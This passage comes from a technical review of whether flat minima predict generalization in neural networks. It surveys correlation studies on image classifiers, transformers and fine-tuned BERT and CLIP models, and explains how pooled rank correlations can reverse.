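where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues and I is the identity matrix. A direction with curvature far above λ counts as nearly 1, and a direction with curvature far below λ counts as nearly 0. With λ = 0.01, eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.0001 give a soft rank of 2.0. Raising the largest eigenvalue to 10,000 multiplies the trace by about 100 and leaves the soft rank at 2.0. The measure is close to a count of the directions that the data determine.

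For a large number n of training examples and a small λ, they prove that the expected generalization gap in the loss is approximately the soft rank divided by n. A soft rank of 2,000 with 20,000 examples would mean a gap of about 0.1. The result holds for the usual squared and cross-entropy losses under two main conditions. The network must be calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and its errors and its uncertainty must not be correlated with the derivatives of its outputs.

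One answer to Dinh and colleagues is that rescaling changes the weight-decay penalty. In the two-weight network, the penalty at (10, 0.1) is about 50 times the penalty at (1, 1), so (10, 0.1) is no longer a minimum of the penalized loss. As λ goes to zero, the soft rank becomes the ordinary rank of the Hessian, which rescaling does not change.

In experiments with three small architectures on three image datasets, Shoham and colleagues computed each measure from the training data, using the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. The soft rank had a τ of 0.84 with the generalization gap, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue. The networks differed in training-set size (5,000 to 20,000 examples) as well as in learning rate, batch size and weight decay, so part of the high τ may reflect differences that a comparison on a single loss surface would exclude. These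 values also measure correlation with the gap rather than with test error.

When a network is not calibrated, the estimate needs an extra factor, roughly the network's squared error divided by its uncertainty. This factor can't be estimated from training data if the network overfits, because the training errors vanish faster than the uncertainty and the factor goes to zero. On new data the network makes confident mistakes, so the factor can become very large. Qiao and Wang's flat, overconfident networks are an extreme case, and the soft rank measured on their training data would not show that they generalize badly.

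## Correlation studies on small image classifiers

Much of the support for the flat-minima hypothesis comes from experiments rather than theorems. Researchers train a set of networks with different hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as batch size and learning rate), measure each network's sharpness, and check whether the sharper ones do worse on test data. The early studies used image classifiers that are small by today's standards.

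### Small and large batches

Large batches let us divide the examples among many processors, but practitioners had noticed that they tend to lower test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues looked for the reason in the shape of the loss. They trained six networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), speech recordings (TIMIT), and small photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). For each network, they compared batches of 256 examples with batches containing 10% of the training set. They trained each version five times with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, until the training loss stopped improving.

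Their sharpness measure, described earlier, was the percentage rise in loss within a box around the weights. Here each weight w could move by up to 0.001(|w| + 1). The table gives averages over the five runs.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
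| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

All the networks had training accuracy above 98%, but the large-batch networks scored 0.2 to 5.3 points lower on test accuracy than the small-batch ones, and their minima were roughly 9 to 220 times sharper. The loss around these minima rose quickly only within a small subspace, about 5% of the dimensions, and stayed fairly flat elsewhere.

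Keskar and colleagues thought the noise in small-batch steps pushes the weights out of sharp valleys until they settle in a flat one. To test this, they saved a small-batch network after each of 100 epochs (passes over the training data) and continued training each saved copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs ended up sharp and inaccurate, while copies from later epochs were flatter and more accurate. Apparently small-batch training had by then reached a flat valley, and the weights stayed there during large-batch training.

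However, the increase in sharpness is a poor guide to the loss in accuracy. The MNIST network became 167 times sharper and lost 0.2 points, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network became 9 times sharper and lost 3.1 points. This comparison is loose because the networks have different loss surfaces, but an experiment in the paper's appendix avoids that problem. Keskar and colleagues retrained the four convolutional networks with data augmentation, using randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images. The deep CIFAR-100 network then reached 65.9% accuracy with large batches and 63.1% with small ones. Its large-batch sharpness was still 271, and they describe the small-batch values as similar to those without augmentation. The sharper network was therefore more accurate, so the paper that revived interest in flat minima also contains evidence against the strong hypothesis.

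The comparison also changed the number of updates, not only the noise in each step. With 50,000 training images, a batch size of 256 gives about 195 updates per epoch and a batch size of 5,000 gives 10. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that the shortage of updates causes the drop in accuracy. They found that the distance between the weights and their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, at every batch size. A particle wandering over a random landscape moves the same way when it has to climb ever higher barriers. The number of updates needed to reach a wide valley at distance d therefore grows exponentially with d, so a run with few updates may never get there.

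Hoffer and colleagues then trained networks with batches of 4,096 and corrected the procedure in three steps:

1. They raised the learning rate. The random part of an update has a variance proportional to η²/M, where M is the batch size, so they multiplied η by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes. Going from 128 to 4,096 examples means a learning rate 5.7 times as large.
2. They changed batch normalization, a common layer that rescales a unit's values by their mean and spread over the batch. Their version computes these statistics over groups of 128 examples instead of the whole large batch.
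3. They lengthened training until the large-batch network had made as many updates as the small-batch one, which takes 32 times as many epochs.

A 44-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 reached 92.8% accuracy with small batches and 86.1% with large ones. The three corrections, added in turn, raised the large-batch result to 89.3%, 90.5% and 93.1%. In a VGG network, an older convolutional design, they raised it from 84.1% to 88.6%, 91.5% and 93.0%, compared with 92.3% for small batches. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that large batches have no inherent generalization problem. These figures only partly support their claim that the number of updates explains the gap, since in the VGG network the larger learning rate recovered 4.5 points and the extra updates only 1.5.

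Hoffer and colleagues found that more time at the initial high learning rate improved the final network even when the validation error (the error on held-out data) had stopped falling, though the benefit appeared only after they lowered the learning rate. So training until the loss stops improving, as Keskar and colleagues did, doesn't rule out a shortage of updates. Hoffer and colleagues assumed that flat minima matter and tracked distance rather than sharpness, so we can't tell from their results whether the corrected networks were flatter. The results do show that batch size, learning rate and training time can compensate for one another, so a comparison that changes only the batch size can't isolate the effect of sharpness.

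### Ten thousand convolutional networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination of seven hyperparameters with three values each, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. The hyperparameters were batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, the optimizer, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Five repetitions and a second dataset, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

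They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01. Had they trained every network for the same number of epochs, some would have fitted the training data better than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in generalization. They left out data augmentation because many networks could not reach the target loss with it. Nearly all the networks ended with more than 99% training accuracy, so ranking them by generalization gap or by test error gave almost the same order.

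Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures by computing Kendall's τ between each measure and the generalization gap. A high τ over a mixed collection of networks can mislead. A measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth and orders them randomly when their depths are equal gets an overall τ of 0.36. They therefore added a second score, Ψ. They calculated τ within each group of three networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, such as learning rate, averaged over the groups for that hyperparameter, and then averaged over all seven hyperparameters. The depth measure gets a Ψ of only 0.11.

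| Measure | Overall τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound, with the length of the weight vector | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average-case sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Path norm (sums products of squared weights along paths through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Variance of the gradient at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
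| Length of the weight vector | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound from the largest singular value of each layer | −0.54 | −0.43 |

The sharpness measures did best as a family. For the best of them, Jiang and colleagues searched for the largest perturbation, relative to the size of each weight, that keeps the training error at 10% or less even in the worst direction they could find. The score is the inverse of that perturbation, so it is high for networks that tolerate only small changes. Its overall τ of 0.48 means that it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. For comparison, they also ranked the networks by the true generalization gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which gave a τ of 0.71 and a Ψ of 0.49.

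The results depended heavily on the details of how a measure was defined. For example, a PAC-Bayes bound based on average-case sharpness had a Ψ of 0.36 when it used the distance of the weights from zero, but 0.07 when it used their distance from the starting point.

The study gave each optimizer its own three learning rates, from 0.01 to 0.1 for SGD with momentum and from 0.0001 to 0.001 for Adam and the similar method RMSProp. This made it possible to compare each measure with a simple rule that ranks networks by the hyperparameter itself. For the learning rate, the rule predicts a smaller generalization gap at higher rates.

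| What differs between the networks | τ of the best sharpness measure | τ of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Optimizer | 0.30 | −0.06 |

Among pairs of networks that differed only in learning rate, sharpness correctly predicted which had the larger generalization gap about 88% of the time, and the learning rate alone did so about 87% of the time. Measuring sharpness therefore added almost nothing to what could be predicted before training. The distance of the weights from their starting point predicted the gap nearly as well (τ = −0.72), and networks whose weights had moved farther tended to have smaller gaps.

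Sharpness measures fail most clearly on dropout. More dropout almost always reduced the generalization gap, but the best sharpness measure barely tracked the change, and several others ranked the networks in the wrong order more often than not. Dropout must therefore improve generalization largely in ways these measures don't capture.

Jiang and colleagues also used a test from causal inference to try to tell whether sharpness affects generalization or only correlates with it. They estimated how much knowing which of two networks is sharper reduces uncertainty about which has the larger generalization gap. For the best sharpness measure, the reduction was 17%. It fell to 12% when the learning rates of both networks were already known, a larger drop than for any other single hyperparameter, and to 5% when the least favorable pair of hyperparameters was known. Sharpness therefore carried some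 information beyond the hyperparameters they checked, but the learning rate accounted for a good part of the correlation. They acknowledge that the networks were relatively small and that the results cover only convolutional classifiers on two image datasets.

### Averages and worst cases

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging a measure's results across experiments. A measure that always predicts correctly in nine experiments out of ten and always predicts the wrong direction in the tenth has a high average, but a theory that explained generalization should not fail systematically anywhere in the range it is meant to cover. They therefore judged each measure by its worst experiment.

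They trained 10,000 convolutional networks, varying the learning rate, depth, width, dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN) and number of training examples. Each experiment compared two settings that differ in one respect, such as depths of 3 and 4. Ten random seeds per setting give 100 pairs of networks. The error of a measure is the share of pairs that it orders wrongly. They discarded pairs whose test errors were too close to distinguish with 10,000 test images, which left 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

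Across 1.6 million ranking comparisons, each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction for every pair in at least one experiment, so no measure did better than chance in the worst case. Most measures did predict the effect of more training data, but the effect of depth was harder to predict. A PAC-Bayes measure based on relative average-case flatness performed well when the depth went from 3 to 4 and failed completely when it went from 4 to 5, and almost all its failures came from CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, several measures were reliable over most experiments. A related sharpness-based bound failed there mainly for very wide networks with small learning rates and few training examples, and for shallow networks with large learning rates.

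For changes in the learning rate, Dziugaite and colleagues found that measures based on weight norms did better than the others. In the grid of Jiang and colleagues, a sharpness measure scored highest for these changes, but one ratio of norms came close. The two studies are hard to compare because their training setups differed. For SGD, Jiang and colleagues used learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1, while Dziugaite and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.01, without dropout, weight decay or learning-rate decay. Dziugaite and colleagues also included only average-case sharpness among their 24 measures, so they didn't test the worst-case measure that did best in the earlier comparison.

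The worst-case standard is strict, since one bad experiment among hundreds is enough to fail a measure. By that standard, none of the 24 measures orders networks correctly under all the conditions tested. For choosing between a few trained networks, the share of experiments in which a measure fails is more useful, and by that criterion the better sharpness measures did reasonably well on SVHN.

### Other optimizers, and rescaling during training

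The studies described so far mostly tested which hyperparameters can be varied with sharpness still ranking the networks by test error. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) kept the task fixed and changed the optimizer. The experiments used two-class versions of MNIST (digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9), with 500 training images, and CIFAR-10 (cars against cats), with 5,000. To get networks with very different test errors, the researchers added varying numbers of deliberately mislabeled images to the training set. The networks learned both the correct and the wrong labels, and their test error rose with the number of wrong labels they learned.

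With plain SGD, flatter networks had higher test accuracy, though with a lot of scatter. With Adam or Entropy-SGD, the correlation broke down in a small fully connected network, where changing the optimizer changed the sharpness a lot but the test error only a little. The breakdown was milder in a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The result for Entropy-SGD is a little surprising because the method is designed to seek flat regions, and the experiments don't show why it happens.

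Another weakness of the experiment, which Jiang and colleagues had warned about, is that it spreads out test errors artificially by adding wrong labels. A measure that detects memorized wrong labels may still be poor at ranking networks that all learned from clean data.

Zhang and colleagues also followed the fully connected network on MNIST through training. After it reached zero training error at epoch 140, its predictions stayed the same, but its sharpness kept falling as the cross-entropy shrank. At epoch 639 they rescaled the weights by a factor of 5.9, using Dinh and colleagues' transformation. The sharpness jumped, as expected from the theory, then fell back quickly as training continued. The steep gradients at the rescaled point briefly pushed the network off its solution, but it soon returned to nearly the same function.

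Ordinary training moved away from the rescaled copy, so such sharp copies of good networks may be rare among networks that people train. The result comes from one small network, and it doesn't make sharpness a reliable measure of generalization, because changing the optimizer alone was enough to break the correlation.

As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues proposed the prior probability P(f) of the function that the network has learned. Imagine drawing the weights at random from the distribution used to initialize the network, many times over. P(f) is the share of draws that produce the same predictions as the trained network on the training and test inputs. Rescaling doesn't affect it, because P(f) depends on what the network computes and not on which weights compute it. A simple bound connects it to test error. For a function with no training errors, with probability at least 1 − ε,

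test error ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/ε)] / n

where n is the number of training examples. With 500 examples and ε = 0.05, a function with P(f) = 10⁻²⁰ has a test error of at most 9.8%, while for P(f) = 10⁻⁶⁰ the limit is 28%.

These probabilities are too small to estimate by sampling, so the researchers used Gaussian processes, which describe how very wide networks behave at initialization. In their experiments, log P(f) followed test accuracy closely, and changing the optimizer made almost no difference. They see flatness as an imperfect local measure of the same thing, because a function that occupies a large volume of weight space tends to have flat regions. However, estimating P(f) takes a lot of computation and requires the test inputs, though not their labels. The test errors in these experiments also ranged widely, and the small differences between well-tuned networks may be much harder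 to predict.

### Fragile measures and newer ones

Zhang and Louis (2025), from the same Oxford group, extended the criticism in *Position* to most measures computed from a trained network. They call a measure fragile if small changes to training greatly alter its value or trend while the test error barely moves. Their main example is the path norm of a 50-layer residual network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm starts near 10⁵ and falls steadily as the training set grows. With Adam at the same learning rate, it is near 0.1 and fluctuates. With Adam at 0.001, it starts above 10⁵ and falls by four orders of magnitude. The test error is similar in all three cases.

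PAC-Bayes measures, which include average-case sharpness, were less sensitive to such changes, but one of the best-regarded gave almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors on these datasets differ widely. Zhang and Louis also showed that the learning rate itself can be misleading. They proved that when normalization layers make a network's output independent of the scale of its weights, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same function at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitable, changing weight decay. The weights can become enormous in the second run, and any measure that depends on their size grows with them.

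Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to the optimizer and learning rate, since both influence generalization. They object only to large changes in a measure when the predictions and test error stay essentially fixed. They want anyone who proposes a measure to report how it behaves across learning rates and optimizers, across datasets of different difficulty, and after the network has fitted its training data. Their preferred benchmark is a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training set. It tracked the difficulty of the data well, but by construction it can't reflect any effect of the optimizer or learning rate.

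Meanwhile, others have continued to improve flatness measures. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive an exact formula for the Hessian trace of the last convolutional layer, where earlier work often relied on random estimates. It applies to networks that average the output of this layer over the image and convert the averages directly into class probabilities. For one image,

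tr(H) = ‖φ‖² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where φ is the average patch of features entering the layer and pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. The trace for the whole training set is the average over its images. Taleghani and colleagues then adapt relative flatness, one of the measures that rescaling leaves alone, to convolutional layers. They report a strong positive correlation between this measure and the generalization gap across families of convolutional networks, and suggest using it to decide when to stop training.

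Using the formula takes little computation and removes one source of error, but the trace still falls as the network becomes more confident. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so a confident mistake counts as just as flat as a confident right answer. The measure also describes only one block of the network, so it doesn't capture sharpness elsewhere.

### What a correlation across hyperparameters can show

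If raising the learning rate lowers both sharpness and test error, the lower sharpness may be the reason for the lower test error, or the learning rate may affect the two separately. Kendall's τ is the same in both cases. Ψ can't distinguish them either, because it isolates one hyperparameter at a time and that hyperparameter can still be the common cause. The causal test used by Jiang and colleagues goes further, but Dziugaite and colleagues point out that it holds at most two hyperparameters fixed at once, which leaves the other five free to create a correlation.

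Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the problem with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Training picks the shortest weight vector that meets a fixed margin requirement, and a short vector then goes with a low bound on test error. But doubling the vector after training worsens the bound without changing any predictions. The vector's length is informative only because of how training chose it. Sharpness may likewise indicate how well networks trained by a certain method generalize, but stop being informative when we change it directly.

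Hyperparameters are known without measuring anything, so a sharpness measure is useful for prediction if it ranks networks better than they do. In the grid of Jiang and colleagues, it clearly did so only for width and the choice of optimizer, where both the measure and the hyperparameters scored low. These scores also leave the weak hypothesis open.

To find out whether sharpness itself affects generalization, we have to change it deliberately. One way is to add a sharpness measure to the training loss as a penalty, but Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for not doing this with the measures they studied. The penalty may make the loss harder to minimize, so that training fails to reduce the measure. Ordinary training may also already keep the measure low, in which case the penalty would change little even if a low value did cause good generalization.

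## Correlation studies on transformers and fine-tuned models

Most of the networks in the studies above were small and convolutional. Large models today are mostly transformers, which mix information across words or image patches through attention, and practitioners often fine-tune a pretrained model on a new task instead of training from random weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness, which rescaling does not change, predicts test error in these settings. They measured it on four collections of large models trained by other groups and on small networks they trained themselves. They found no support for the strong or the weak hypothesis in any setting, although one of their measures did better on one collection than this conclusion suggests.

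### Comparing models on one loss surface

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only models with the same architecture and training data, so that the models shared a loss surface, and measured sharpness without augmentation. Training could still differ in learning rate, weight decay, augmentation or mixup (training on blends of two images and their labels).

This rule excludes comparisons between networks of different depth, where Jiang and colleagues' best sharpness measure had scored highest. It also excludes comparisons between training sets with different numbers of wrong labels.

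The main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness, in which each weight w may move by at most ρ|w|. In the two-weight network with output ab and target 1, the worst perturbation at ρ = 0.1 moves (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11). The output is 1.21 in both cases, so the loss rises by the same 0.022.

In a real network, we have to search for the worst perturbation. For the large models the procedure was as follows:

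1. Take 2,048 training examples and split them into 8 batches of 256.
2. For each batch, start at a random point within the allowed limits and take 20 steps that increase the loss. Each step moves every weight in proportion to its size, and any weight that exceeds its limit goes back to the limit.
3. At set checkpoints, if progress has been poor, halve the step size and return to the best point so far.
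4. Record the largest rise in loss for each batch and average the 8 values.

This search method, Auto-PGD, comes from research on adversarial examples, where it finds small changes to an image that fool a classifier. It adjusts its own step size, so it needs no tuning for each model. On CIFAR-10, the sharpness values after 50, 100 or 200 steps looked the same as those after 20.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured average-case adaptive sharpness, using 100 random perturbations per batch. They computed both measures at several radii ρ, with and without logit normalization, which removes the effect of a classifier's overall confidence.

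### Vision transformers on ImageNet

The first collection contains 56 ViT-B/16 models, which are vision transformers that cut images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Steiner and colleagues trained them from scratch for 300 epochs on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then for another 20,000 steps. The models cover every combination of seven augmentation strengths, two weight decay strengths, two final learning rates, and training with or without dropout and stochastic depth (which skips random layers during training). Their test errors range from 21.8% to 37.2%.

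At ρ = 0.002, the τ between worst-case sharpness with logit normalization and test error was 0.08. If sharpness and test error were unrelated, τ for 56 models would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so 0.08 is not evidence of a relationship. Without logit normalization, τ was −0.42, so the sharper of two models had the lower test error in 71% of pairs. Normalized sharpness separated the models trained with dropout and stochastic depth from those trained without them, but the two groups did not differ in test error in the same way.

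The table gives the range of τ over three radii for this collection and the other three. Here τ is the correlation between sharpness and error on the ordinary test data, so a positive value favors the flat-minima hypothesis.

| Models | Worst-case, normalized | Worst-case, not normalized | Average-case, normalized | Average-case, not normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 transformers trained on ImageNet | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.42 to −0.34 | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.55 to 0.13 |
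| 54 transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k | −0.49 to −0.45 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| 72 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.08 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.21 to −0.03 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.37 to 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.04 |

The exception is average-case sharpness with logit normalization on the first collection. Its τ of 0.46 means that it ordered 73% of pairs correctly, so lower sharpness tended to go with lower test error, as the weak hypothesis predicts. The second collection has the same architecture and range of training settings, but its models were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with many more classes, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. On these models, the same measure had a negative τ, between −0.25 and −0.11.

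The ImageNet models pretrained on the larger dataset generalize better than those in the other collection, but they aren't flatter. Their worst-case sharpness is much higher, and their normalized average-case sharpness is about equal or higher.

### Fine-tuned models and unfamiliar data

CLIP is a model pretrained to match images with captions, on far more images than ImageNet contains. Wortsman and colleagues had fine-tuned one CLIP vision transformer on ImageNet 71 times with randomly chosen learning rates, numbers of epochs, weight decay, label smoothing and augmentation, which gives 72 models including the original. Sharpness didn't identify the models with the lowest ImageNet error. The rank correlation τ between worst-case sharpness at ρ = 0.002 and ImageNet error was 0.04 with normalization and 0.20 without.

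Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested the models on data unlike the training photographs, because many researchers expect flat minima to help most on such data. The table shows τ between worst-case sharpness at ρ = 0.002 and out-of-distribution error.

| Test images | Normalized | Not normalized |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | −0.28 | −0.18 |
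| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers often get wrong) | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | −0.47 | −0.51 |

The flatter models tended to do worse on all four datasets. On ImageNet-A, the sharper model of a pair had the lower error 79% of the time without logit normalization. The pattern was strong but not universal, as a few average-case sharpness measures correlated positively with error at the largest radius (up to 0.26 on ImageNet-R).

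The likely reason is the learning rate. Models fine-tuned with a higher learning rate were flatter, but they also moved further from the original CLIP features, which work better on unfamiliar images. Andriushchenko and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. It can't be tested cleanly on this collection of models because several other settings varied along with the learning rate.

The BERT collection isolates the effect of the random seed. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language transformer, 100 times on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the seed, which sets the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All of them do about equally well on MNLI's own test data, but very differently on HANS, a test set built to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence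 follows from another if it reuses the same words. For example, "The judge saw the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The judge was seen by the lawyer", although every word in it except "saw" appears in that sentence.

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness for 50 of these models. At ρ = 0.0005, the correlation τ between worst-case sharpness and test error was at most 0.04 on MNLI and on three parts of HANS. The models have nearly the same error on MNLI, so that result is weak evidence. The HANS result is more informative because test error on its word-overlap examples ranges from 45% to 95%. On those examples, τ was −0.09 with logit normalization and −0.24 without. For average-case sharpness, τ reached −0.58 at one radius, so flatter models tended to do worse there.

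### A controlled test on CIFAR-10

These results could differ from the earlier ones because the models are transformers, the datasets are larger, or the models are further from a minimum. To separate these explanations, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks (18-layer residual convolutional networks) and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs each.

The learning rate ranged from 0.05 to 5 for the ResNets and from 0.005 to 0.5 for the transformers. About half the runs used mixup, and about half used strong augmentation. Some also used SAM, a training method designed to reduce sharpness. The analysis included only networks with a training error of at most 1%. More of the ResNets than of the transformers met this threshold.

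They computed 12 versions of sharpness, each at four radii. Each version measures the worst case or the average case, limits either the total length of the perturbation or the change to each weight, and is standard, adaptive, or adaptive with logit normalization. Each cell of the table gives the range of 16 values of τ between sharpness and test error.

| Sharpness | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
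|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.14 to 0.30 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Adaptive | −0.53 to 0.26 | −0.68 to −0.07 |
| Adaptive with logit normalization | −0.52 to 0.30 | −0.44 to −0.11 |

All 48 correlations for the transformers are negative. Transformers with the same test error could differ tenfold in sharpness, and the flattest one never had the lowest test error. For the ResNets, no version of the sharpness measure had a correlation above 0.30, which means that each ranked at most 65% of pairs in the right order. Over the whole collection, the adaptive measures, which rescaling cannot distort, did no better than the standard ones. Distortion by rescaling therefore doesn't explain why sharpness ranks these networks so poorly.

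The correlation also depends on the radius. For the ResNets, worst-case adaptive sharpness with logit normalization and a limit on each weight had a τ of 0.30 at ρ = 0.001, 0.21 at ρ = 0.004 and −0.04 at ρ = 0.008. Two versions of sharpness put the best ResNets among the flattest, each at a single radius, but other networks that were nearly as flat did much worse.

Distance from a minimum and dataset size can't fully explain the weak correlation between sharpness and test error, because the correlation was also weak in small networks that fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Architecture seems to matter, since the ResNets showed a clear trend that the transformers mostly lacked. However, that trend appeared only among networks trained with the same augmentation and mixup settings.

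### Why a trend within groups can vanish or reverse

Within each group of ResNets that shared the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated. Across all the ResNets, the τ between the main sharpness measure and test error was 0.30 with logit normalization and −0.36 without. An example with six made-up networks illustrates how both results can hold.

| Network | Augmentation | Sharpness | Test error |
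|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 1 | 7% |
| B | no | 2 | 8% |
| C | no | 3 | 9% |
| D | yes | 4 | 3% |
| E | yes | 5 | 4% |
| F | yes | 6 | 5% |

In all six pairs of networks from the same group, the flatter network has the lower error, so τ = 1 within each group. But in all nine pairs with one network from each group, the sharper network has the lower error. Over all 15 pairs, τ = (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

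In general, if s is the share of pairs that lie within a group,

pooled τ = s × (τ within groups) + (1 − s) × (τ between groups)

With 200 networks in four equal groups, only about 25% of pairs are within a group. A measure that ranked networks perfectly within each group and at random between groups would have a pooled τ of about 0.25, close to the 0.30 for the ResNets. For the pooled τ to be −0.36 despite a positive trend within groups, the sharper network must usually have had the lower test error in pairs from different groups.

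Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained ResNet-18 with and without random crops and rotations, using ten random seeds and the same initial weights and data order for both versions. On CIFAR-10, augmentation raised test accuracy from 72.0% to 88.6%. It also raised two rescaling-invariant measures of sharpness: relative flatness from about 35 to 2,900 and the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.03 to 3.9.

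Mason-Williams and colleagues report the same general pattern in VGG networks and vision transformers, and they warn that pooling different architectures can reverse apparent trends. They suggest that sharpness reflects how complicated a function the network has to learn. When they trained small networks to separate two rings of points, moving the rings closer together made the networks sharper, although all of them still classified every test point correctly.

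The size of the jump on CIFAR-10 is probably also partly due to differences in confidence. Neither measure removes the effect of confidence, and augmentation keeps a network from fitting its training data as closely. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy and generalization gap that Mason-Williams and colleagues report imply a training accuracy of about 71% with augmentation and nearly 100% without it. The augmented network is then much further from a minimum of the training loss, which may explain part of its higher sharpness.

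Whether to pool the groups depends on the question. Someone choosing a learning rate with the augmentation already fixed needs only the within-group trend, and for ResNets sharpness is informative within groups. The strong hypothesis is about all networks on the same loss surface. Augmentation during training doesn't change the surface on which Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness, so the pooled correlation is the right test of that hypothesis.

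### Sharpness as a record of the learning rate

Earlier work had linked higher learning rates to lower standard sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness was also lower at higher learning rates for both ResNets and transformers, especially among models with the same augmentation and mixup settings. They found the same pattern in the fine-tuned CLIP models.

The link between higher learning rates and flatter minima explains much of the disagreement between settings, because the effect of the learning rate on test error varies. Higher rates tend to lower test error when training a ResNet from scratch, so the flatter networks also generalize better. For the transformers trained on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, all runs converged within 200 epochs, and the learning rate changed sharpness but had no visible effect on test error. With augmentation, higher rates lowered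 the transformers' test error, and several sharpness measures correlated with test error within that group. When fine-tuning CLIP, higher rates damage features that are useful on unfamiliar images, so flatter models do worse on those images.

Studies that vary several hyperparameters may provide less independent evidence than they appear to. When a higher learning rate helps, the benefit is closely tied to the noise in SGD's steps, which also depends on batch size, momentum and, in networks with normalization layers, weight decay. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the usual correlation studies vary exactly these settings. A sharpness measure can therefore correlate with test error across a large grid because it tracks one quantity, the amount of noise.

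### Limits of the evidence

The large collections are realistic because they consist of models that other groups trained for other purposes. But nobody designed them to isolate a cause, and the CLIP runs in particular changed several settings at once. Many of these models also stopped training well short of zero training error. At such points worst-case sharpness mostly reflects the slope of the loss, so a low correlation on ImageNet doesn't show that curvature is uninformative. Average-case sharpness avoids this problem, and it was the version that tracked test error on the first ImageNet collection.

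The CIFAR-10 experiment largely avoids the problem, since every network in it has a training error of at most 1%. But a low training error doesn't guarantee a low loss. Networks trained with mixup also learn blended labels, so they may not be at a minimum of the loss on the original images.

Each measure was tested at only three or four radii, and the results at different radii sometimes have opposite signs. With this many combinations, a few moderately high correlations would appear by chance, so the 0.46 on ImageNet needs to be confirmed on a second collection of models. The ImageNet-21k models did not confirm it. Reducing the batch size used for measuring sharpness from 128 to 64, 32 or 16 did not change the trend on CIFAR-10, and using the generalization gap instead of test error changed the ImageNet correlations only slightly.

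### New measures on the same models

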